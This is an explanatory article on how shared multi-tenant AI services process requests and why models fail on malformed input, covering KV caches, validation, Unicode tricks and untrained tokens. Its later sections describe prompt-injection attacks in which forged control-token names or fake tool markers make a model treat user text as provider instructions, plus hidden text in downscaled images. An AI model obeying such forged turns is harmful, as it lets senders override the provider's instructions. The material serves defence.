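# Checking input and separating users in shared AI systems

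## How a shared AI service handles a request

A shared AI service is one running system of language models, servers and databases that answers requests from many customers at once. Most commercial chat assistants work this way, as do the interfaces that other companies' software uses to call a model. Each customer, whether a person or an organisation, is a tenant, and the service is a multi-tenant system. Both terms come from cloud computing. ITU's *Cloud computing*, a collection of standards from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, defines multi-tenancy as requiring that tenants and their data be "isolated from and inaccessible to one another". Under that definition, a service that leaked data between tenants would not be multi-tenant, but in everyday use the term covers any service that several tenants share, and its engineers have to keep them separate.

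Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions* describes an arrangement in which tenants may all use the same model but generally cannot see each other's data.

Suppose a freight company and a law firm subscribe to the same assistant. A dispatcher at the freight company types "Is the Rotterdam order still late?" At the same moment, a solicitor at the law firm asks for a summary of a contract. For the next few seconds, the same machines will process both requests.

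### From login to model input

The dispatcher is one of perhaps hundreds of users under the same tenant. At login, the service checks who the dispatcher is (authentication) and issues a digital credential. *Introducing and applying tenant context*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the usual pattern, in which the credential identifies both the tenant and the user. The system passes it from component to component so that memory, stored knowledge and tools can each apply the right company's settings.

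The request then reaches the application, the ordinary software between the customer and the model. Everything that arrives there is user input, including the typed question, attached files, settings such as a maximum reply length, and identifiers such as the number of the conversation to continue. That number identifies a session, a series of exchanges that belong together.

A language model does not remember earlier requests in a session, so the application stores the history and sends all of it again at every turn. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, describes how this works for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on the servers of the internet company Cloudflare. An agent's input starts with a long system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) and a description of every tool. The application sends each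 new message together with all the earlier messages, replies and code.

The application often adds documents too. In retrieval, it searches the company's stored files for passages relevant to the question and copies them into the prompt. The length of a prompt is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model handles as single numbers. The dispatcher's question is about 8 tokens long. The system text might add 1,200 tokens, the tool descriptions 1,800, the earlier conversation 2,500 and two delivery records 3,000. These figures are invented but not unusual. The model would receive about 8,500 tokens, and the question the dispatcher just typed would make up less than a thousandth of them.

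The model input is the data the model finally receives. It is larger than the user input and, unlike it, consists of numbers: token numbers for text, arrays for images, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Because the instructions, history, documents and question form one long sequence, reserved control tokens mark its structure, such as where the user's message ends.

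### Inside the serving engine

The application sends the prompt to a serving engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model on GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM. The engine checks the request, gives it a unique number, converts its text to tokens and puts it in a waiting queue. At each step, a scheduler selects which requests run next. It schedules requests already in progress first, then fills the remaining room from the queue.

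The model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it produces the rest, one token per step, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The scheduler can mix the stages, so in a single step the model may read part of the dispatcher's prompt and add one token to the solicitor's summary.

Requests that run together form a batch. Gordic explains that vLLM joins all the sequences in a batch end to end into one long "super sequence" and computes them in a single pass. The freight company's tokens and the law firm's tokens are therefore neighbours in one array. Position numbers and a mask, which sets which tokens may influence which, prevent the text of one request from affecting another.

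During decode, the GPU must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, from its memory to produce a token. Batching lets it use one reading for many requests. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* gives measurements for Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The system produced 125 tokens a second with one request in progress and 2,192 with 64, more than seventeen times as many on the same hardware. Each of the 64 users still got about 34 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

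Giving each customer separate hardware is expensive. According to Chen and colleagues, the weights of the earlier Kimi K2.5 take up about 560 gigabytes, so loading the model requires at least eight H100 GPUs, each with about 80 gigabytes of memory. A law firm that asked a few hundred questions a day would leave its GPUs idle nearly all the time.

### The KV cache and its blocks

Each new token depends on all earlier ones, so without stored results the model would have to reprocess the entire prompt for every token of the reply. The engine avoids this by keeping a KV cache in GPU memory, which holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at every layer. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value is what the token contributes if it is relevant. With these stored, the model computes keys and values only for the newest token.

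The key-value cache is large. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated its size for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, which is small by current standards. For each token, the cache stores a key and a value, each of 5,120 numbers, at each of 40 layers. At 2 bytes per number, this takes up 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a full sequence of 2,048 tokens.

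Earlier engines reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest possible reply. Most replies were far shorter, and the gaps between stretches were often too small for other requests to use. Kwon and colleagues profiled such systems and found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the KV cache memory held token data. They built vLLM on PagedAttention, a method modeled on the way operating systems divide memory into pages of equal size. PagedAttention splits the KV cache into fixed-size blocks that can lie anywhere in memory, and the engine allocates them as a sequence grows. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025), a later survey, reports an efficiency of up to 96% for this scheme.

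In vLLM, a block holds 16 tokens by default, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks, and the dispatcher's roughly 8,500 tokens take just over 530. These blocks need not be adjacent, and some may lie between blocks of the solicitor's contract. The engine uses a record of which request holds which blocks to find the right ones. When a request ends, its blocks return to a common pool that requests from all tenants draw on.

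With prefix caching, the engine can also keep finished blocks and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, skipping that part of prefill. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that reusing a shared opening of 2,119 tokens on a small model cut the wait for the first token of the reply from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. Assistants that put the same system text before every conversation benefit most.

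In large installations, the cache moves between machines. Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate servers because the two stages strain different parts of a GPU, and it sends each request's cache from the prefill server to the decode server. Its engineers also describe a store that lets one server reuse a cache that another computed.

### Tools and the reply

If the dispatcher's question needs fresher information than the stored delivery records contain, the model outputs a request for a tool, such as a search of the freight company's order system, instead of an answer. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model never connects to a data source directly. The application finds the tool request in the model's output, checks it against its rules, asks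 the user for approval where the rules require it, and only then passes it on. The result is added to the conversation history, and the engine runs again on the longer prompt.

Finally, the engine converts the reply's tokens back into text. The application saves the text in the session and sends it to the dispatcher.

### Dedicated, shared and mixed deployment

A provider can run the two companies on shared or separate equipment. AWS's *Agent deployment models* distinguishes dedicated deployment, which it calls "siloed", from shared deployment, which it calls "pooled". In a dedicated deployment, each tenant has its own agents and computing resources. In a shared deployment, all tenants use common ones. Mixed deployment combines the two, so the law firm might have a private agent for contracts and use the same scheduling agent as everybody else. Reasons to pay for separation include legal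 requirements and "noisy neighbours", tenants whose heavy use slows the service for the rest.

AWS's guidance for multi-tenant architectures treats the choice between shared and dedicated infrastructure as a trade-off between isolation and cost. It suggests that a provider may give its busiest customers their own infrastructure and have less active customers share. The service tier named in a contract may not show which resources are shared. In one design that AWS outlines, premium tenants get reserved model capacity and standard tenants use what is available. Reserved capacity guarantees speed, but the provider must decide separately whether to store tenants' records in separate database tables or in one table with a tenant label on each row. A customer with a private database may still share GPUs with other customers.

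In a fully shared deployment the two companies' data meet in these places:

| Place | What lies side by side | What keeps it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Application database | Session histories | A tenant label that every query must include |
| Document index | Passages from both companies' files | A filter by tenant during retrieval |
| Batch | Tokens of both requests in one sequence | Position numbers and the mask |
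| KV cache | Blocks of both prompts and replies | The engine's record of who holds which block |
| Prefix cache | Blocks from finished requests | Often only a difference in the opening text |
| Tools | Connections to both companies' systems | Separate credentials and the application's rules |

Most of these barriers rely on software to track which data belongs to which request, rather than on physical separation. Cloudflare reports that hundreds of requests read and write the same physical KV cache, and that at its volumes "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly".

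### Two failures, and three kinds of protection

Two things can go wrong for the dispatcher. Malformed input, such as a delivery record that arrives cut off or garbled, can lead the model to produce a fluent reply about the wrong order. The service can also expose data, showing the dispatcher part of the solicitor's contract or showing the solicitor the freight company's records. Engineers tend to treat the first as a quality problem and the second as a security problem, but the first can cause the second. In 2026, 155 replies to over-long prompts on Cloudflare's service contained other customers' text, according to *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

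Three easily confused kinds of protection guard against these failures. Suppose the dispatcher's software asks for document 20417. Validation checks whether 20417 is a whole number of a permitted length. Authorisation checks whether this user may have the document. Isolation is meant to stop a mistake from reaching another tenant if a check is missing or a component fails.

If document 20417 is the solicitor's contract, validation still accepts the number because it is well formed. Authorisation also allows the request if the application checks only the dispatcher's role, because dispatchers may read documents. AWS's *Tenant isolation* explains that a user can pass both authentication and authorisation and still reach another tenant's resources. The application can stop the request by comparing the tenant that owns the document with the tenant in the dispatcher's credential. A good sanity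 check, a test of input before use, therefore covers the owner as well as the form, size and range.

AWS treats isolation mostly as limiting each request's access to resources that belong to its tenant. This doesn't cover leaks that happen when nobody requests anything improper. If the engine gives the dispatcher a block that still holds part of the contract, and then reads that part by mistake, every access rule may have worked as written. A broader American government security control, which CSF Tools' *SC-4* reproduces, calls for preventing "unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources". Its guidance expressly includes information that earlier users have left behind.

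## Why models go wrong on malformed input

When a delivery record arrives cut off or garbled, the dispatcher's assistant will usually answer anyway. Ordinary software often stops with an error, for example when it expects a date and gets half of one. A trained model is a long series of multiplications and additions, which work on any numbers as long as the array has the right shape. Training tunes the model's weights to produce good outputs for inputs like those in the training data. The model has no output that means "invalid" unless the developers add one.

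### Softmax always picks something

Models that choose among several options usually end with softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. With scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability of option i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Every term is positive, and the denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are.

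Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits, and somebody uploads a photograph of a shoe. If the three scores are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier labels the shoe a cat. Scores of −50, −51 and −52 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Even if the network scores the shoe very low on all three animals, the probabilities don't show it.

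A language model applies softmax across its whole vocabulary each time it produces a token, so any sequence of token numbers leads to a next token. No separate part of the model inspects the prompt first. Assistants sometimes reply that a record looks incomplete, but they generate that reply like any other, when training has made it likely for that prompt.

### One income, six answers

With two options, softmax reduces to the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In an invented example, a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, using z = −4 + 0.08 × income in thousands. An income of 40,000 should be entered as 40, which gives a z of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31. If another program sends it as 40,000 instead, z is 3,196. The probability is then about 10⁻¹³⁸⁸ below 1, and a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The model is most confident on an input far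 outside its training data because z keeps rising with income at the same rate.

Other faults in the same field give other answers:

| What arrives as "income" | z | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (correct) | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 (wrong unit) | 3,196 | 1 after rounding |
| 0 (code for "missing") | −4 | 0.02 |
| −999 (another code for "missing") | −83.92 | practically 0 |
| 52 (the applicant's age, from a swapped column) | 0.16 | 0.54 |
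| NaN ("not a number") | NaN | NaN |

The swapped column is probably the most dangerous row, because its result of 0.54 looks like any other, while a probability of exactly 1 may make an employee suspicious. The two codes for a missing value are also a problem. Each is a reasonable convention in some database, but the model treats both as real incomes, so an applicant who left the field blank gets a near-certain prediction of default.

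NaN is the value a computer stores for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Arithmetic on NaN generally gives NaN again, and every test of whether it is larger or smaller than another value returns false. If a loan applicant's probability is NaN, a rule that approves loans above 0.5 turns the applicant down, while a rule that rejects them below 0.5 lets the applicant through. In softmax, a single NaN score makes every probability NaN because they all share one denominator. Infinity, the other non-finite value, can do the same, since infinity divided by infinity is undefined. In a shared serving engine, arrays containing these values can have further effects, including crashes.

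### When training and use prepare data differently

Wrong units often come from a mismatch between two programs that are each correct alone. The script that prepared the lender's training data may have divided incomes by 1,000, while the web service built later passed them on unchanged. Both programs pass their own tests. Image models can fail in a similar way because some software libraries store colours in the order red, green, blue and others in the order blue, green, red. An image read in the wrong order still has the right array shape, but its red and blue values are swapped, so a blue sky becomes orange.

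Language models can have the same mismatch in their tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build it separately from the model, often from different data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched a wide range of open models for tokens that almost never appeared in training. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, nearly all the ASCII control characters seemed untrained, including the tab and the carriage return. Windows programs traditionally end every line of a text file with a carriage return, so an ordinary file could have an untrained token at the end of each line. Land and Bartolo suspect that text was cleaned differently in training than in use. They recommend preparing the tokenizer's training data, the model's training data and live requests in the same way.

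### Cut-off text and broken encodings

A prompt that ends early is still a valid sequence of tokens. If an instruction in a delivery record reads "Release the container only after customs clearance" and the application cuts it after three words to fit a length limit, the model receives "Release the container", with no sign that a condition is missing.

Encoding errors turn characters into different ones. Computers store text as bytes, and UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one to four bytes per character. Software that wrongly reads UTF-8 as the older Latin-1 encoding turns "Malmö" into "MalmÃ¶". A large language model will often still recognize the city, but a smaller model may not, and a database search for the exact name will fail.

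Land and Bartolo found that the tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, had no token for one rare byte that UTF-8 allows. When text contained that byte, the tokenizer substituted the control token that marks the end of a document. A stray character in a user's file could thus produce an end-of-document marker that neither the user nor the application had sent.

### Characters that people cannot tell apart

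People see the shapes of characters on a screen, while a model receives each character's code number. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look alike but have different numbers. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) observed that the language systems of its time had no built-in information about how similar characters look. Replacing characters with look-alikes substantially lowered the systems' accuracy but had little effect on human readers.

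Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four ways in which the displayed text and the stored text can differ:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen but still reach the tokenizer. They can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.
- Look-alikes replace a common token with a rare or unknown one.
- Direction codes, which exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear within English text, make the display order differ from the stored order.
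- Deletion codes remove a character from the display and leave it in the stored text.

In one example, a person sees "Send money to account 1234", but the digits are stored in reverse order, so a translation system produced a French sentence about account 4321. In another, a filter's estimate of the likelihood that an insult was toxic fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the insult looked the same to a reader.

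The team tested eight systems, five open models and three commercial services, on five tasks, including translation, toxicity detection and judging whether one sentence contradicts another. For each sentence, an automatic search looked for the most damaging places to make zero to five changes. On 250 toxic sentences, look-alikes, direction codes and deletions cut the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. In the contradiction task, the researchers tried to force each of the three possible labels in turn. This worked a third of the time with no changes, since one of the three labels is already the right answer, and up to 80% of the time with five changes.

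Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models. Boucher and colleagues think that the tokenizers probably discarded them, or that the training data had contained them. Either way, the harm depended on how each system prepared its text, which users can't see.

Current chat models differ from these small, specialised ones. Many of today's tokenizers break an unfamiliar character into bytes instead of replacing it with an "unknown" marker, so more of the information survives. Text messages can still carry deceptive characters, though. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent messages containing invisible and look-alike characters between phones. They arrived intact over both SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android and iOS, so a service that takes in text messages can't rely on the network to remove these characters.

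### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Some tokens cause trouble even though every character in them is ordinary. Any string that is frequent enough in the data used to build a tokenizer gets its own token, but the model may then train on other data where that string hardly occurs. Land and Bartolo traced several of StarCoder2's odd tokens to a single document, which ran "Lorem ipsum" words together to show how long a Java variable name can be.

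When a model goes wrong on a token that was missing from its training text, the fault lies in the token's input embedding. In most of the models tested, training adjusts this embedding only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the embedding stays near its random starting value or shrinks toward zero, so the model receives numbers that carry no meaning.

Land and Bartolo used this to find such tokens without access to the training data. They ranked each model's tokens by how closely their embeddings resembled untrained ones, then tested the top 2% with prompts that would make the model repeat almost any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed bad if the model's probability of repeating it stayed below 1%. To see what they missed by testing only the top 2%, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of the open model OLMo. They found 191 bad tokens, 175 of which they had already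 found in the top 2%.

Researchers confirmed 67 weak tokens in GPT-2 XL, 556 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3,161 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Such tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of them, either making up other text in place of the string and then being unable to tell the two apart, or falling into repetition. GPT-4o's new tokenizer introduced new weak tokens, including a single East Asian character that seemed to make the model end its reply.

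A dispatcher is unlikely to type any of these strings, since most are fragments of user names, program code or advertising. An assistant that copies web pages or source files into its prompts will receive them more often. The affected strings change with every new tokenizer, so a fixed list goes out of date.

### Accidents and adversarial examples

Most of the faults described so far are accidental. An adversarial example is an input chosen deliberately to mislead the model. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, uses that term only for inputs that an attacker crafts. An adversarial example can have a permitted size, format and range, so it can pass a check for malformed data.

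Tiny changes to an input can affect a model's output far more when they are chosen deliberately than when they are random. Suppose a model scores images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, a viewer could not see the difference. When every change is in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which is enough to move a probability from 0.05 to 0.95. When the directions are random, the changes nearly cancel. The score then typically shifts by about 0.015, and the probability moves by less than a thousandth.

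This is why Boucher and colleagues' success rates are a poor guide to how often accidental errors cause failures. Their search kept 32 candidate versions of each sentence and improved them over up to ten rounds, which took about seven minutes per sentence for translation. An invisible character accidentally copied from a web page is a single change in a random place. Their examples still fall between the two categories, because an attacker selects them but they contain unusual characters that a service can look for, whereas the altered image contains nothing unusual.

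### How much noise current models tolerate

Random typing errors are a better test of accidents. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in each of 10% of the words in a question. They either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent characters. They used four tests: yes-or-no questions about a passage, two tests of common sense and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words. Accuracy, averaged over the four tests, fell for every model:

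| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The figures for the OpenAI models come from only 100 questions per test. That is enough to show the drop, but barely enough to support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning makes it worse.

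One explanation is that a wrong letter breaks a word into rare fragments. The model loses the familiar token, and the fragments also get an outsized share of its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. In one arithmetic problem, typing errors lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63 and changed the answer from the correct 14 to 4. Fillers such as "um" also lengthen a prompt, but they don't break any words, and they did almost no harm. Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of the clean arithmetic problems, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped characters.

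Correcting the text first did not reliably help. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the loss in one condition but made results worse in others, because it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with a different real word. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the noisy questions, its accuracy on the passage questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it also changed details that the answers depended on.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, altered six multiple-choice tests in several ways. Changes to words, such as typing errors, extra spaces or words run together, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Each average uses the most harmful change on each test. Stray spaces, quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for these two models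 and by nearly 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. Letting Claude reason step by step made it more accurate overall but hardly more robust. Its average loss on the worst word changes shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38.

The effect of malformed input also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduced typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70% in several languages. At 10%, Qwen models were nearly as good as they were without typos at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their performance on arithmetic fell far more.

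### Do newer models still need checks?

A developer could decide with some justification to wait for better models, because part of the older evidence was an artefact of marking. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wording of the same prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. But Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, showed how rigid scoring can produce such gaps. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 wordings. Under the usual automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. When another language model judged whether each answer was right in substance, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

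Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the format, though, and left the characters intact. Marking can't explain Zhu and colleagues' results either, because they scored prompts with fillers and prompts with typing errors the same way, and only the typing errors lowered the scores. And when human markers checked answers in Hua and colleagues' study, the answers to 27% of the questions were right under some wordings and wrong under others.

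Models can repair damaged input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small models only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. The models could often still continue the sequence correctly. To find out how, Garg and Beck replaced the model's internal values at single positions with those from the undamaged sequence and measured the effect on the answer. In the first layer, the damaged positions mattered about twenty times as much as the others, but a few layers later the intact positions dominated. The pattern also held in pretrained language models.

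That kind of repair works only when the surrounding text contains the answer. The missing term in 2, 4, _, 8 is easy to restore, but an order number or a quantity that a record mentions only once is not. Zhu and colleagues measured the difference on arithmetic problems that the models had solved when clean. When swapped characters hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they hit only words. It is a little unfair to blame the models for the 77%, since turning 48 into 84 changes the problem and a person would get it wrong too. Better models will not fix errors of this kind, because the right number is no longer in the input.

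Larger models are less affected by plain misspellings. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by about one point, although swapped characters lowered its arithmetic score by 13. The newest models of late 2026 are stronger than any in these typing-error studies and may well lose fewer points. But even on clean questions, they are less dependable than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average was 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

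Failures are also hard to spot. Garg and Beck trained a simple detector on the first layer's internal values to predict which damaged prompts would lead to wrong answers. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tenth of prompts it rated riskiest contained about a quarter of all failures, 2.6 times as many as a random tenth. The detector could help decide which answers to verify, but verifying only that tenth would miss about three quarters of the failures.

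A misspelling such as "Roterdam" will rarely matter to the dispatcher. But if two digits of the order number are swapped before it reaches the assistant, the number is still well-formed. If it belongs to a real order, the assistant will describe the wrong shipment as fluently as the right one.

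## Checking what users send

Ordinary software has to check each request before it reaches the model, because a model will answer almost anything. These checks must run on the provider's servers. GitHub (2022) warns that attackers can always bypass checks on the user's side, because they control the browser. A web page can still alert users to an empty field before sending the form.

The checks run in a fixed order because most of them depend on earlier ones. Software can't read a field before decoding the bytes, and it can't compare two dates before confirming that both fields contain dates. Checks that need little computation run early, so that the system can refuse an oversized request without doing much work.

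| Check | What goes in | What the service tests | On failure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request size | Raw bytes | Total size, counted as the bytes arrive | Stops reading and refuses | Small compressed files that unpack to huge ones |
| Encoding | Bytes of each text field | Whether they are valid UTF-8 | Refuses and names the field | Text that another program garbled earlier, such as "MalmÃ¶" |
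| Normalisation | Decoded characters | Length, after converting the text to a standard form | Refuses text that has grown too long | Look-alike letters from other alphabets |
| Schema and types | Named fields | Required fields, correct types, no unknown fields | Refuses and names the field | A wrong value of the right type |
| Ranges | Single values | Minimum and maximum | Refuses or asks the user | A wrong value within the range |
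| Relations | Several values together | Whether they contradict each other | Refuses or asks the user | Errors that agree with each other |
| File parsing | Attached files | Real format, page count, unpacked size | Refuses or sets the file aside | False statements in a sound file |
| Rate and length | The sender's recent requests and the finished prompt | Requests per minute, number of tokens | Delays or refuses | A single harmful request of normal length |

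### Normalise first, then check

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows several ways to store the same text. The letter "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form. NFC, one such form, merges only variants that should always look and behave the same. NFKC also merges characters that look different but stand for the same thing. The full-width "＜" used in East Asian typography becomes an ordinary "<" under NFKC but stays as it is under NFC.

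Suppose a service refuses "<" in a field that a web page will later display, because browsers treat "<" as the start of a command. If the service checks input before normalising it, a full-width "＜" passes the check and then becomes an ordinary "<". OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, part of a secure-coding guide, shows the same mistake with file paths, where unusual dots and slashes get past a search for the ordinary ones. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises developers to decode and normalise input before validating it, and never to decode the same input twice. A second decoding could produce characters that nobody has checked.

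NFKC can damage ordinary text by turning "10⁹" into "109" and "2¼ tonnes" into "21⁄4 tonnes". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text, and the Consortium's *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers. A service can use an NFC copy for the model and an NFKC copy for comparisons. The software for cleaning up scanned books described in *Institutional Books* (2026) does this and never stores the NFKC copy. The check still has to cover the form the next component will use, and some tokenizers apply NFKC themselves.

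Normalisation can also make text longer. One Arabic character that stands for a whole phrase becomes 18 characters under NFKC, so a message of 1,000 such characters would grow to 18,000. The service therefore has to measure the length again after normalising. Joining two normalised texts can produce text that is not normalised, for example when the first ends in "e" and the second begins with a separate accent. An application that builds its prompt from pieces needs to normalise the text after joining them.

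Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* cautions that normalisation can't remove every alternative spelling. It leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a different letter from the Latin "a", and it leaves zero-width spaces in place. Deleting all invisible characters would be crude, since Thai and Khmer use zero-width spaces to mark where a line may break. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) suggests comparing the raw text with the normalised text, logging what changed, and banning invisible characters only in text bound for risky places, such as code or a database query.

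Text can also be hidden inside other text. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of payments by AI agents, the input scanner recognised full-width letters, zero-width characters and Greek or Cyrillic look-alikes, but missed instructions written in Base64 or URL encoding, two ways of representing data as plain letters and digits. The study proposes decoding these before the scan, repeatedly if necessary. This seems to contradict MITRE's advice, but a service can repeatedly decode a separate copy for scanning and then discard it, as long as it decodes the copy it uses only once.

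### Fields and files

A schema lists the fields that a request may contain and the type of each. The application should reject requests that contain unknown fields as well as those that lack required ones. If it instead copies every field it receives into its own record, a sender can add a "tenant" field and choose which tenant the application treats them as.

A range rule has to state which values to accept. The lender's model in the previous section expected incomes in thousands, so a sensible rule might accept values from 8 to 400, which stops 40,000, 0 and −999. A rule that only rejects values below 8 or above 400 would let NaN through.

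Checks on relations between fields catch contradictions, such as an applicant aged 24 with 30 years of employment. But suppose income is recorded in thousands and a program swaps the age and income columns. An applicant aged 52 who earns 40,000 then reaches the model as a 40-year-old who earns 52,000. Both values are in range and consistent with each other, so no check on the form of the input will detect the swap.

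Attached files need their own checks. OWASP's *V5*, the file-handling chapter of a security standard, says developers should document which files an application accepts, and lists crashes, unauthorised access and full disks among the risks. A file's name may not match its contents, so the parser has to examine the contents. A Word document is a compressed archive of XML files, and a small archive can unpack to thousands of times its size, so the parser should count bytes as it unpacks and stop at a limit.

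XML also has a feature called external entities, which lets a file make the parser fetch another file and insert its contents. On a shared server, this could copy the server's files into a document and from there into a prompt. A security standard from the UK's Department for Education requires developers to turn the feature off and reject files that use it.

### User text that looks like a control token

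Applications usually write control tokens into a prompt as text names, and the tokenizer turns each name into its reserved number. Most tokenizers do this wherever the name appears, including in a user's message or an uploaded file. If a document contains the name of the control token that ends the user's turn, it can therefore end that turn, and the model can read the text after it as the provider's instructions. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers and found that every one could turn message text into a control token.

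Deleting these names from user text stops the forgery but damages honest requests, such as a programmer's question about a chat format. Yang and colleagues asked five models 200 questions about text that contained control-token names. The models answered 2.2% correctly when a filter deleted the names, about 24% when it replaced their characters with look-alikes, and 59.9% when the tokenizer encoded the names as ordinary characters.

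To encode user text this way, the application uses two routes. It inserts its own control tokens directly as numbers. All other text goes through a copy of the tokenizer from which the developers have removed the table of control-token names, so a name splits into ordinary pieces like any other string. If E(t) is the set of tokens that this copy produces from a text t, and C is the set of control tokens, then

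E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

This means that no message can contain a control token, whatever its sender types. The guarantee doesn't depend on a list of forbidden strings.

Many tokenizers have a setting that is supposed to do the same, but it covers only the tokens that developers labelled "special". With the setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers that Yang and colleagues tested could still produce a control token, most often one that marks a tool call, a tool's result or the model's reasoning. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the setting failed to cover tool markers in 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations, which together cover 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models. A provider can test its own tokenizer by encoding every control token's name as user text and checking the output for reserved numbers.

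How much ordinary encoding helps depends on the model and the attack. Zhan and colleagues put forged markers in tool results and encoded the same characters either as special tokens or as ordinary text. Ordinary encoding produces more tokens, so they padded the special-token version to the same length. Ordinary encoding lowered the attacks' success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 8 points, because the model recognised the fake turn from its wording.

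Yang and colleagues found that encoding user text as ordinary tokens had a smaller effect when the system prompt only described the task. A forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with control tokens and 92.8% with ordinary ones. The encoding mattered much more when the prompt also told the model to treat the user's message as data, and on Llama-3.1-8B the success rate fell from 98.3% to 50.0%. With the plain system prompt, however, ordinary tokens raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%. Encoding user text as ordinary tokens is still the right default, because it prevents users from inserting control tokens and adds almost no overhead, but a model may still obey text that looks like a new turn. Preventing that requires filters and limits on what tools may do.

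### Check the image that the model will see

Services often shrink large images before passing them to a model. When an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels is reduced to 512 by 512, each new pixel replaces 16 old ones. The simplest method keeps only one of the 16, while others give some pixels more weight than their neighbours. The small image can therefore show text that nobody could see in the large one.

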